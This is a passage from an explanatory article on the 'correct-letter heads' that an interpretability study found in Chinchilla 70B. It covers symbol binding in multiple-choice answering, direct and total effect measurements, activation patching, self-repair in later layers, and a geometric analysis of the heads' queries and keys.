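# Correct-letter heads in multiple-choice question answering

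## Multiple-choice prompts and the parts of a transformer

Correct-letter heads are components of large language models that help turn a chosen answer into a letter. When a prompt lists options A to D and asks for one of them, these heads attend to the label of the chosen option and raise the probability that the model outputs that letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues described them in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Circuit analysis is a kind of interpretability research that looks for the parts of a network behind a specific behaviour and tries to work out what each part does. Earlier circuit analyses had mostly studied very small language models, such as a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Multiple choice looked like a good test on a big model because part of the task is purely mechanical.

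A prompt of this kind looks like this:

```
Which of these is a renewable source of energy?
(A) coal
(B) oil
(C) sunlight
(D) natural gas
Answer: (
```

The next token should be C. To predict it, the model has to identify "sunlight" as the right option text, and it also has to give the label in front of "sunlight" in this prompt. Only the first task requires knowledge about energy. If "sunlight" moves to a different position in the list, it is still the right answer, but its letter changes.

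In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) named this ability to connect labels with option texts "symbol binding" and showed that it can fail badly. In one example, the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and OpenAI's GPT-3 gave A the highest probability. When they reversed the order, so that A meant French beans, GPT-3 still gave A the highest probability.

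### What happens to the prompt inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Chinchilla's version of such a prompt each label letter is a token of its own, and the last token is the open bracket. That last token is the final position, where the model predicts the answer letter. (The bracket is there for a dull but necessary reason: without it, the model spreads its probability over several almost identical tokens for the same letter.)

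The model keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. At the end, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

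Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP (a multilayer perceptron, the other standard component of a transformer). So the logits at the open bracket are

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\left(x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{80}\Big[m_\ell + \sum_{i=1}^{64} h_\ell^i\Big]\right)$$

where $x_0$ is the encoding of the bracket, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $h_\ell^i$ is the output of head $i$ in that layer, and RMS is the root mean square of the summed vector, which the model uses to rescale it. If one treats the RMS as a fixed number, the rest is addition. Each of the 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs then has its own separate share in the logit for C, and a researcher can read that share off.

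An MLP works on one position at a time. It can transform the information that is already there but can't fetch any from elsewhere in the prompt. Moving information between positions is the job of the attention heads. A head at the final position computes a query $q$ from the residual stream there. From the stream at each position $j$ that it can attend to, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Then

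$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q \cdot k_j), \qquad h = W_O \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The weights $a_j$ add up to 1, and they measure how much the head attends to each position. The matrix $W_O$ converts the weighted mix of values into the vector that the head adds to the stream. (Real models also scale the dot products and encode token positions, which makes no difference here.)

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it moves from there. The head's queries and keys form its QK circuit, which determines where it attends, while its values and output matrix form its OV circuit, which determines what it moves. In the example, a correct-letter head needs a query at the open bracket that matches the key at C, and an OV circuit that turns the value at C into a higher logit for C. Heads in different layers can also work together, as when a later head's query depends on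 what an earlier head added to the stream at the open bracket.

The causal mask is the restriction that matters most for multiple choice. It blocks attention to later positions, so the vector at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The label C comes before the word "sunlight", so the residual stream at C can't contain information from that word in any layer. Replacing "sunlight" with "diesel" would leave the vector at C unchanged. That vector can contain the identity of the letter, the fact that this is the third item in a list, the question, and the texts of options A and B.

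By the time the model reaches the label D, it has processed the other three options, and if all three are wrong then D must be right. Lieberum and colleagues also describe a method that would work for any label. A head could give no attention to labels that come after the right answer, and attend to each of the others more strongly the more wrong answers come before it. In the example, A has no wrong options before it, B has one, C has two, and D comes after the right answer, so C gets the most attention. They thought it plausible that one head in Chinchilla does some variant of this.

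The model could find the correct letter in two obvious ways. Each option's text comes after its label, so if option C is "sunlight", an early head could copy the letter C to the "sunlight" token, and a later head at the final position could retrieve it from there. Alternatively, the model could first find the correct option text, move a pointer such as "third item" to the final position, and use the pointer to look up the label. A correct-letter head fits the second route because it attends to the label itself, but then something has to supply the pointer to its query.

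### Measuring what a component contributes

Because the logits are a sum, a component's direct effect is the easiest to measure. This effect is what the component's output adds to the logits without passing through later components. It equals the output at the final position multiplied by $W_U$ and divided by the RMS. In the example, a head has a direct effect on the answer if its output raises the logit of C relative to those of A, B and D.

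The direct effect misses components that work through others. The total effect is the change in the output when someone replaces a component's activation (the vector it produces) and lets all later components respond. A head that brings "third item" to the open bracket might add nothing directly to the logit of C and still have a large total effect, because a later head needs that information to find the label. But if later components compensate for the replacement, the total effect looks smaller than the direct effect, and Lieberum and colleagues list this as a concern about their own results.

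The usual way to measure a total effect is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations in one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input. (The same technique goes by the names causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, among others.) For the example prompt it would go as follows:

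1. Swap "coal" and "sunlight", so that the right answer is A, run the model on this version, and save the output of one head at the final position.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but put the saved output in place of the head's own.
3. Check the logits. If the model now prefers A to C, the head's output contains something that matters for the choice.

The second prompt determines what the patch tests. Swapping coal and sunlight changes both the correct option's position and its letter, so this patch can't separate their effects. Keeping the order and relabelling the options Q, Z, R and X would change only the letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) note in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the choice of the second prompt essentially defines the task under study, and they use separate prompts for a swapped symbol and for swapped content.

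Path patching narrows the intervention to a single connection. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, changes the output of one sending head, freezes all the other heads at their original values, and lets only the inputs of the chosen receivers change. Here one could pass an earlier head's changed output only into the query of a correct-letter head, and see whether the correct-letter head's attention moves from the label C to the label A.

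Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers and without intervening on the computation. At the open bracket, it might show that C first scores higher than the other letters at, say, layer 25. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses it together with activation patching and explains that projection alone gives no causal evidence and can't detect information in a form that the unembedding doesn't translate into tokens. A pointer like "third item" could be present at the open bracket for several layers without favouring any letter, so finding no favoured letter in the early layers is only weak evidence that the information is absent.

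### Symbol binding is a skill of its own

Researchers commonly score a model on a multiple-choice question in one of two ways. In scoring by label, they show the model the options and take the letter with the highest probability. In scoring by text, they compare the probabilities the model gives to the option texts. If a model automatically learned to match options to their letters (symbol binding) as it gained knowledge, the two scores should rise together.

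Robinson and colleagues compared GPT-3 with Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, GPT-3 got 41% by label and 57% by text (taking the best of three ways to score by text). Codex got 83% by label and 66% by text, so its gain was much larger by label than by text. Code seems unlikely to teach a model that much elementary science. Robinson and colleagues suggest that it teaches symbol binding, since code is full of dictionaries and list indices.

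Lieberum and colleagues found a similar split between sizes of Chinchilla. They used MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 exam-style questions with four options each, and put five solved examples before each question ("5-shot"). The 1-billion-parameter model got 25% by label and 27% by text, both about chance. The 7-billion model got 26% by label and 32% by text, so it has some of the relevant knowledge but can't express it as a letter. The 70-billion model got 68% by label and 65% by text.

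A score of 32% is not far above chance, though, so this is weak evidence on its own. The same paper therefore includes a synthetic task that needs no knowledge. Each question asks which of four options corresponds to a given token, such as the word fragment "concent", and one option is exactly that token. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. The smaller models' loss (the average negative log probability of the right letter) equalled that of a uniform guess over four letters, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so they had learned that the answer should be A, B, C or D, but nothing about which one.

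In 2023, symbol binding seemed to appear only in very large models. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that small models lacked it because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is inherently hard to learn.

Later results fit that guess much better than they fit a need for size. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a copying task called Colors. A typical question states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and offers four colours. All the models in their study could produce the colour word itself every time, so a wrong letter on this task points to the format and not to missing knowledge. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, Olmo went from near-random to near-perfect. Training ran to about 652,000 steps, so this happened within the first sixth of it, in a model the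 same size as the Chinchilla that never got off the floor. (Neither paper varies the training data, so the explanation from rare examples is still a guess.)

Even smaller models manage it now. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from Alibaba, scored more than 20 points above chance on Colors, on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 open models both by label and by text. Some of their 5-shot MMLU results:

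| Model | By label | By text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 54% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 47% | 37% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 65% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 47% |

Qwen3-1.7B-Base comes close to the 68% of the big Chinchilla with about a fortieth of the parameters. (The text scores are less comparable between the two papers, since they depend on how one corrects for the length of the options.)

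Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest base model from Meta's Llama family, is the exception. On the grade-school science questions of ARC-Easy, it scores 67% by label with no examples in the prompt. With five examples, its score by label drops to 46%, while its score by text rises from 55% to 69%. The examples clearly didn't remove any knowledge of science, so the problem must be in matching the answer to its letter. The instruction-tuned version of the same model stays at about 75% by label in both settings. At this size, symbol binding seems to be present but fragile.

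Lee and colleagues also conclude that part of the gap between the two scores comes from the kind of task, with text scoring suited to continuations and label scoring to explicit comparisons. On HellaSwag with no examples, Llama-3.1-8B scores 25% by label, which is chance, and 78% by text. The same model scores 65% by label on MMLU, also with no examples, so it can bind symbols. A low label score on a benchmark can therefore have causes other than a failure of binding, and the copying tasks are better evidence of whether a model can bind symbols.

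## How correct-letter heads were identified in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues first searched for components that add directly to the logit of the correct letter, then looked at where the attention heads among them attend. They used six MMLU topics on which the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla does especially well, assuming that this would make the circuit easier to find. They gave the model each question without solved examples.

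Chinchilla has 5,200 heads and MLPs to consider at the final position. Patching each of them on 128 prompts would take more than 660,000 runs of a very large model. Measuring their direct effects took only 128 runs, because the logits are a sum of the components' contributions, and one ordinary run per prompt gives every component's direct effect at once.

### Scoring 5,200 components

Take a prompt $p$ and a component whose output at the final position is $f(p)$. Its direct contribution to the logits of the four letters is

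$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U^{ABCD} f(p)$$

where $W_U^{ABCD}$ is the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to the tokens A, B, C and D. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change any probability, so only differences between logits matter. Lieberum and colleagues therefore subtract the mean over the four letters:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta(p) - \underset{ABCD}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\Delta(p)$$

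A component's score is the entry of $\Delta_{\text{net}}$ for the correct letter, averaged over 128 randomly sampled prompts. Here are three invented components on a prompt where C is right:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Net effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Component 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Component 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

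Component 1 behaves as expected of a correct-letter head. Component 2 scores zero, although it raises all four letters by 2 relative to the rest of the vocabulary, which some component must do for the model to answer with a letter. This baseline hides such components. Lieberum and colleagues found several while exploring but set them aside because they wanted to know how the model picks one letter over the others. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have detected component 2, but it would also have given positive scores to components that only suppress ordinary words.

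Component 3 gets a positive score without raising C. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any measure based on logit differences has this weakness, and they advise also checking the logits of the individual answers.

The four net effects of a component always add up to zero, which has a useful consequence. Suppose a component favours B by the same amount on every prompt. It gains when B is right and loses just as much, in total, over the prompts where A, C or D is right. If the right answers are evenly spread, its average score is zero. So a component with a high score must respond to the right answer in some way, and can't just have a favourite letter. (A random sample of 128 prompts won't be perfectly balanced, so a very small score could still be luck.)

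### The 45 components

A few components had moderately high scores, followed by a long tail of small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) make up less than 1% of the candidates but account for 80% of the summed positive direct effect.

The 80% is a share of the positive contributions only, because Lieberum and colleagues excluded components with a consistently negative effect from the denominator. If the positive effects added up to 10 logits and the negative ones to −3, the 45 would contribute 8 to a net total of 7. Heimersheim and Nanda describe negative components as an unsolved problem for judging circuits. A circuit with only half of the helpful components can seem to explain all of a model's performance if it leaves out the harmful ones.

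Lieberum and colleagues then tested the 45 components together by activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of all 45 components with those from a second prompt, and scored the result against the second prompt's answer. For comparison, they ran the model normally on the second prompt and scored it against both that prompt's answer and the first prompt's answer. They used 128 prompts for each correct letter. The patch recovered most of the loss and most of the accuracy.

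This is good evidence that the choice of letter passes through these 45 outputs, but not that the 45 components make the choice, because upstream components may already have determined it in the run that supplied the outputs. The success is also partly expected, since components with 80% of the positive direct effect will shift the logits unless other components counteract them. The result mainly shows that the other 5,155 components don't undo the shift.

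Lieberum and colleagues report, without showing the data, that they found largely the same components, including the same correct-letter heads, on the synthetic questions. Because these questions need no knowledge, the result supports the view that the components handle the mechanical part of the task.

### Four groups of heads

To see what the 32 heads do, Lieberum and colleagues plotted where each one attends from the final position. Attention weights alone can mislead, because they always add up to 1, so a head with nothing to fetch must still attend somewhere. If the value vector at that position is close to zero, the head moves almost nothing. They therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, giving the value-weighted attention $a_j \lVert v_j \rVert$. (This corrects for how much a head moves, but it doesn't reveal whether the vector has anything to do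 with letters.)

The heads fell roughly into four groups:

- Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right option, so their attention shifts from label to label as the right answer changes.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four labels.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. Lieberum and colleagues guess that they strengthen information already in the residual stream, but the guess rests only on their attention pattern and their late position in the network.

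The boundaries between the groups aren't sharp, and a few heads don't fit any group. The head with the largest direct effect is a correct-letter head, L40 H62 (head 62 in layer 40).

A correct-letter head must attend from the final position to the correct label and raise that letter's logit. Attention to the label distinguishes these heads from the "decision heads" that Sun, Kong and colleagues found in four newer model families (*How LLMs Are Persuaded*, 2026).

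Lieberum and colleagues give separate evidence for the two parts of the definition. To test the attention part, they took the queries at the final position and the keys at the labels from a second prompt, computed the resulting attention weights, and patched in those weights without changing the values. This recovered some of the performance, though less than patching all 45 components, so part of the model's choice of letter depends on where the correct-letter heads attend.

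For the second part, they calculated what each correct-letter head would add to the logits if it attended to only one label. The head would favour that label's letter by nearly the same amount whichever option was right. It therefore seems to copy whatever letter it attends to, and its attention carries the information about which option is right.

#### Why a single-letter head isn't enough

Because of the causal mask, a head that always attends to B reads a vector that can contain information about, at most, whether A was right. If A was wrong, the head can't distinguish between the other three answers. The label D is the exception because the first three answers come before it, so the model can identify the correct one by elimination.

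Most single-letter heads also didn't seem to change their behaviour with the right answer. That is a little odd, because a head with a constant output should have an average score near zero. Perhaps the values differ between prompts even where the attention looks the same, or the amount of attention varies slightly. In an informal summary of the work, co-author Nanda mentions a head that attends to B if B is correct, and Lieberum later described a hunch that some of the letter-specialised heads are "proto-correct-letter-heads". The team never investigated this, and Lieberum was unsure whether it was true.

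Four heads could together do what one correct-letter head does, if one attended to A when A is right, another to B when B is right, and so on. This would be attention head superposition, where a computation is spread over several heads and is not clearly visible in any one of them.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan produced this effect in small one-layer transformers. They trained the models on patterns in which several tokens should attend to the same earlier token, but each should lead to a different prediction. One head can't handle several of these patterns without errors, because its OV circuit has no access to the token it attends from. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Whether Chinchilla's single-letter heads work this way is an open question, but the toy result is a good reason not to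 dismiss them just because each one looks useless alone.

#### The letter-specific MLPs

The 13 MLPs are specialised too. Most of them contribute strongly to one or two letters when those letters are correct, but have little or even a negative effect on the others. The correct-letter heads work alongside these MLPs but seem to use a general method for all four letters.

An MLP that raised A by the same amount on every question would score almost zero in the Chinchilla analysis, so the 13 MLPs must be responding to information about the answer that the heads have already brought to the final position. By contrast, *Anchored Answers* (2024) tested models from the GPT-2 family on questions whose right answer was never A, and found MLP layers that raised A above the correct letter. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but too weakly to cancel the preference for A built up in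 earlier layers.

However, an MLP layer contains many neurons, and different ones could be active for different letters. Lieberum and colleagues didn't break the MLPs down further, so the specialisation of a whole layer doesn't show what each neuron in it contributes.

### Why the label isn't first copied onto the option text

The attention patterns help show which of the two routes the model uses to reach the correct letter. The route that copies the letter C onto the word "sunlight" resembles an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. An earlier head records at each token which token came before it, and the induction head uses that record to find what followed the current token when it last appeared.

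The heads that raise the correct letter attend overwhelmingly to the labels, although under this mechanism they should attend to the text of the right option. Of the 32 heads, only L24 H18 and L28 H23 get a meaningful contribution from positions outside the introduction, the labels and the last few tokens. L24 H18 mainly helps the correct-letter heads find the right label and adds little directly to the letter's logit.

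Since the label C can't contain any information from "sunlight", the simplest explanation is that the model has already selected an option before a correct-letter head acts, and that the head attends to the label only to get its letter. The copying route is therefore very unlikely to be the main one in Chinchilla, though it could still make a small contribution.

There is another possibility, the method that finds the right label by the number of wrong options before it. Written as an attention score for label $j$, before the softmax:

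$$s_j = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if the right option comes before label } j \\ \beta\, n_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of wrong options before label $j$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Suppose C is correct and $\beta = 3$. Then A, B and C score 0, 3 and 6, D is ruled out, and the softmax gives C about 95% of the attention. If A is correct, it gets all the attention. The OV circuit then only has to copy the letter.

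With this method, the query could be the same on every prompt, since the keys contain everything needed to find the right label. The final position wouldn't need a pointer such as "third item". The head's attention would still look like that of a correct-letter head, so the attention pattern can't establish which of the two methods a head uses.

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that L30 H45, one of the heads outside the four groups, may use a variant of this method. The method does not seem to explain the correct-letter heads, because their keys identify the right label only in combination with a query that changes with the answer. The methods could also coexist. A commenter on Nanda's summary points out that there is no reason for a model to use only one clean solution if it can use "third item", "labelled C" and "has two wrong answers before it" at the same time.

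### Where direct and total effects disagree

A component with a high direct effect may not matter, since later components can cancel what it adds. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows this in a four-layer transformer, where direct effects are misleading because some components erase what earlier ones wrote. Lieberum and colleagues therefore also measured the total effects of the 45 components. They patched one component at a time from a second prompt into a first and recorded how much the net logit of the second prompt's answer changed.

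A component's total effect agreed only loosely with its direct effect. The two would be about equal if later components didn't react. L24 H18 had a large total effect and a small direct one, which makes sense for a head that works through other heads. But the two components with the largest direct effects had much lower total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for that.

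The results looked worse across 1,024 individual prompts, because each component's total effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt. L30 H26, for example, had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts. When B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. Taken literally, this means that inserting nearly any one of them from a prompt where B is right makes B less likely relative to the other letters, which is hard to reconcile with the joint patch.

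Lieberum and colleagues originally planned to keep only components with both a high direct effect and a high total effect. Given these results, they dropped the total-effect requirement. Later layers may therefore cancel the contribution of some of the 45 components on their list.

They offer several possible reasons for the mismatch:

- Later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, a kind of confidence calibration.
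- Mixing activations from two different prompts may have side effects.
- The direct effects treat the RMS as fixed.
- Other components may act as backups when a patch disturbs the usual ones.

They tested none of these in Chinchilla 70B, but there is relevant evidence from other models.

#### Compensation in later layers

The closest evidence comes from McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at the same lab. In *The Hydra Effect*, they studied the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer's attention heads, or of one MLP, with its output from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement could also disrupt later layers.

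Two reactions were responsible. A later attention layer contributed more, and some late MLPs that normally push down the most likely token did so less once the attention layer promoting it was removed. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer there with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

MLPs that suppress the leading token closely match the guess about confidence calibration, so something similar may well happen in the larger model.

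The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from a different task, from whole layers instead of single heads, and from a model that can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied how models compensate for the removal of single heads, using ordinary text and several model families. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for 0.3. They found such compensation in many later layers. It was usually partial, but it varied widely between tokens even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. The scatter in Chinchilla's total effects is therefore not unusual.

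They also found that the final normalisation may account for about 30% of the compensation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream slightly shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. For example, if a logit is 15, removing a direct effect of 0.5 and scaling up the rest by 2% changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half of the expected loss. Lieberum and colleagues note that patching one component barely changes the final RMS, but the example shows that even a small change can matter. It should matter less for their scores, which are based on comparisons between the letters, because the rescaling then affects only the gaps between them.

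#### Backups or standing counterweights

Patching components one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had documented eight backup heads for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from other heads (an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance). Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three primary heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94. The Chinchilla analysis includes no comparable test, so it could easily have missed any backups.

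Lieberum and colleagues worried that backup behaviour might be an artefact of patching, with no role in the undisturbed model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is present before any intervention. They studied true-or-false questions in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and changed the signal from one or two key neurons in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite answer. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed roughly linearly with the signal, whereas a backup that switches on would be expected to do nothing until the signal became weak enough. Of these 68 components, 52 worked against the signal, and their opposition shrinks as the signal is removed.

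If Chinchilla has counterweights like these, the low total effects of its two strongest components reflect how the model normally works, and the direct effects overstate their importance. This seems at least as plausible as backups that appear only under patching. When B is correct, however, compensation would have to overshoot for nearly all of the 45 components, and neither backups nor counterweights explain why B would differ from the other letters.

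## What the queries, keys and values encode

A correct-letter head attends most to the label whose key best matches its query at the final position. The query and that key must therefore have some piece of information in common, and Lieberum and colleagues considered three candidates. For the prompt in which option C is "sunlight", they are:

- Item number: the query encodes "third item", and so does the key at C.
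- Letter identity: the query encodes "the letter C", and so does the key at C.
- Token position: the query encodes a place in the prompt, such as "token 110", and the key at C encodes that it is token 110.

These hypotheses make different predictions about the key at the third label. If keys encode token position, lengthening the question should change that key, because the label moves to a later position. If they encode letter identity, lengthening the question should not change the key, but replacing the label C with Q should. If they encode item number, neither edit should change it.

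Ordinary prompts can't separate an option's position from its letter, because the third option is always C. The same is true of most training data. A commenter on the informal summary by Lieberum and colleagues pointed out that if the second choice is always labeled B in training, training does not push the model to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second choice".

A model whose inputs nearly always use the labels A to D could learn a fixed translation from "third" to "C", and the query could then match on both at once. This may explain why the query encodes letter identity, even though looking up the letter C seems redundant if it has already reached the final token position.

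*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied a related task, in which models read sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and were asked who loves pie. Nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families combined three ways of finding "Ann": the position of her clause in the list, the associated word "pie", and a direct pointer to the word "Ann". In a list of 20 clauses, position worked well near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour. Four options make a short list, so item number might be enough for multiple choice.

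The direct pointer is the closest counterpart of letter identity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models need it when the target comes before the word the question mentions, because the causal mask stops information about that later word from reaching the target. A label also comes before its option text, so letter identity is a serious candidate too.

### Splitting the attention score into four terms

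For each correct-letter head, Lieberum and colleagues collected the query at the final position and the keys and values at the four labels, on 1,024 MMLU prompts. They then wrote every query and key as the average over the dataset plus a deviation from that average:

$$q = q_\mu + q_\delta, \qquad k_j = k_\mu + k_{\delta,j}$$

Here $j$ is one of the labels A to D. Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

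$$q \cdot k_j = q_\mu \cdot k_\mu \;+\; q_\delta \cdot k_\mu \;+\; q_\mu \cdot k_{\delta,j} \;+\; q_\delta \cdot k_{\delta,j}$$

The first two terms don't contain $j$, so within one prompt they add the same number to the score of every label. As with the logits, this doesn't affect how the softmax divides the attention among the four labels.

The third term does differ between labels, but its query part is the same on every prompt, so it could pick out the right label only if the keys encoded which option is right. The method of counting the wrong options before each label would show up in this term, since it needs no information from the query. The fourth term can also pick out the right label, by matching something in the query that changes from prompt to prompt with something in one of the keys.

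Lieberum and colleagues averaged each term over the 1,024 prompts, 256 for each correct letter. In every correct-letter head, only the fourth term identified the correct label. So either the average query contains nothing like "is this the correct label?", or the keys contain no answer to it. The measurement doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. (It also consists of averages, so it could miss a few prompts on which the keys do give the answer away.)

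The average query probably still helps direct attention to the labels as a group. The heads attend almost exclusively to the labels, although the prompt contains many other tokens, and Lieberum and colleagues guess that $q_\mu$ encodes something like "is this any label?". The deviation from the average would then determine which label the head attends to. They didn't test this separately, and the four-term split can't be used to test it because it includes only keys at label positions.

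The guess has a parallel in a newer model. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) expands attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku into many more terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. One prompt in the paper mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads involved, a constant part of the query interacts with features for names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the prompt. Other terms favour the particular name, for example by matching "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key.

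A constant query can also favour right answers if the keys encode which answer is right. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that the constant part of the query interacts with "correct answer" features, which are present from the text of the right option onwards. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attend to the labels instead, and each label comes before its option's text, so it cannot contain such a feature for that option.

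### Three dimensions and a tetrahedron

Each query and key in Chinchilla has 128 dimensions. To find the directions that distinguish the labels, Lieberum and colleagues pooled the deviations of the queries and keys for each head and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks directions by how much a set of vectors varies along them.

For all the correct-letter heads, the explained variance levelled off after three components, which captured roughly 65 to 80% of the variance in the queries and keys. The team decomposed the values separately, without subtracting the average, and three components captured 80 to 90% of their variance.

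A direction with high variance may not matter to the head, so a test of performance was also needed. The first test recomputed each head's direct effect from three-dimensional versions of its queries, keys and values. The effect was about the same as with all 128 dimensions.

The second test repeated the attention patch, in which a second prompt's queries and keys determine where the heads attend in the first, but with the deviations of those queries and keys reduced to three dimensions. The loss was the same as at full rank, so the discarded variance, between a fifth and a third of the total, is irrelevant to the choice of a label, at least on normal MMLU prompts. The approximation comes only from queries at the final position and keys at the labels and may not hold elsewhere in the prompt, so the team left the other positions unchanged.

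SVD is also more likely to miss a small subspace that matters, compared with methods that search directly for a direction that behaves like a proposed feature. But it is less likely to find a direction that fits the hypothesis by accident, because it doesn't use the hypothesis. Another option is to decompose a head's weights. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) cites several studies in which the features that a head uses tend to line up with the singular vectors of its query-key weight matrix. The weights are the same on every prompt, whereas the three dimensions in Chinchilla come from prompts with the labels A to D and may be specific to them.

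In a plot of the three dimensions for L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, the keys form four tight clusters, one for each label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The query usually points in the same direction as the keys at the correct label, but the queries are much more spread out than the keys. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the keys are the same whichever answer is right, and that the spread of the queries represents the model's uncertainty about the answer.

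No correct-letter head separates all four letters perfectly, because in each one the cluster centres of at least two letters overlap significantly. Perhaps the heads compensate for each other's overlaps, but the paper doesn't test that.

### How the geometry becomes attention

A small example shows how a query selects a label. Suppose the deviations of the four keys are the corners of a regular tetrahedron:

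$$k_A = (1,1,1), \quad k_B = (1,-1,-1), \quad k_C = (-1,1,-1), \quad k_D = (-1,-1,1)$$

The dot product of each key with itself is 3, and with any other key it is −1. If C is right and the query's deviation equals $k_C$, the scores for A, B, C and D are −1, −1, 3 and −1. (This leaves out the usual scaling of the dot products.) The softmax then gives C

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 3e^{-1}} = \frac{20.09}{20.09 + 1.10} \approx 0.95$$

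Here is the attention for this query and two others:

| Query deviation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 1, -1)$, equal to $k_C$ | 2% | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| $(-0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, half as long | 10% | 10% | 71% | 10% |
| $(0, 0, -1)$, halfway between $k_B$ and $k_C$ | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% |

The second query points in exactly the right direction, but its magnitude is too small to concentrate the attention. The third query makes the head attend equally to B and C. The model might produce such a query when its answer is uncertain, if the spread of the queries does represent uncertainty.

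The two shared terms of the score don't affect these percentages, but they matter once the rest of the prompt is included. Suppose there are 100 other tokens, each with a score of 0. With the first query, the four labels together would get only about 17% of the head's attention. If the shared terms add 5 to every label's score, the labels get 97%, and C still gets 95% of that share. An average query that encodes "is this any label?" would have this kind of effect.

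### Why the tetrahedron can't decide between place and letter

It is tempting to treat the three dimensions and the tetrahedron as a discovery about what the keys encode. Most of it follows from having four labels. Every prompt contains exactly one key for each label, so the overall average key is the average of the four cluster means:

$$k_\mu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\bar{k}_A + \bar{k}_B + \bar{k}_C + \bar{k}_D\right)$$

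After subtracting $k_\mu$ from each, the four means add up to zero. The fourth is then determined by the other three:

$$\bar{k}_D - k_\mu = -\left[(\bar{k}_A - k_\mu) + (\bar{k}_B - k_\mu) + (\bar{k}_C - k_\mu)\right]$$

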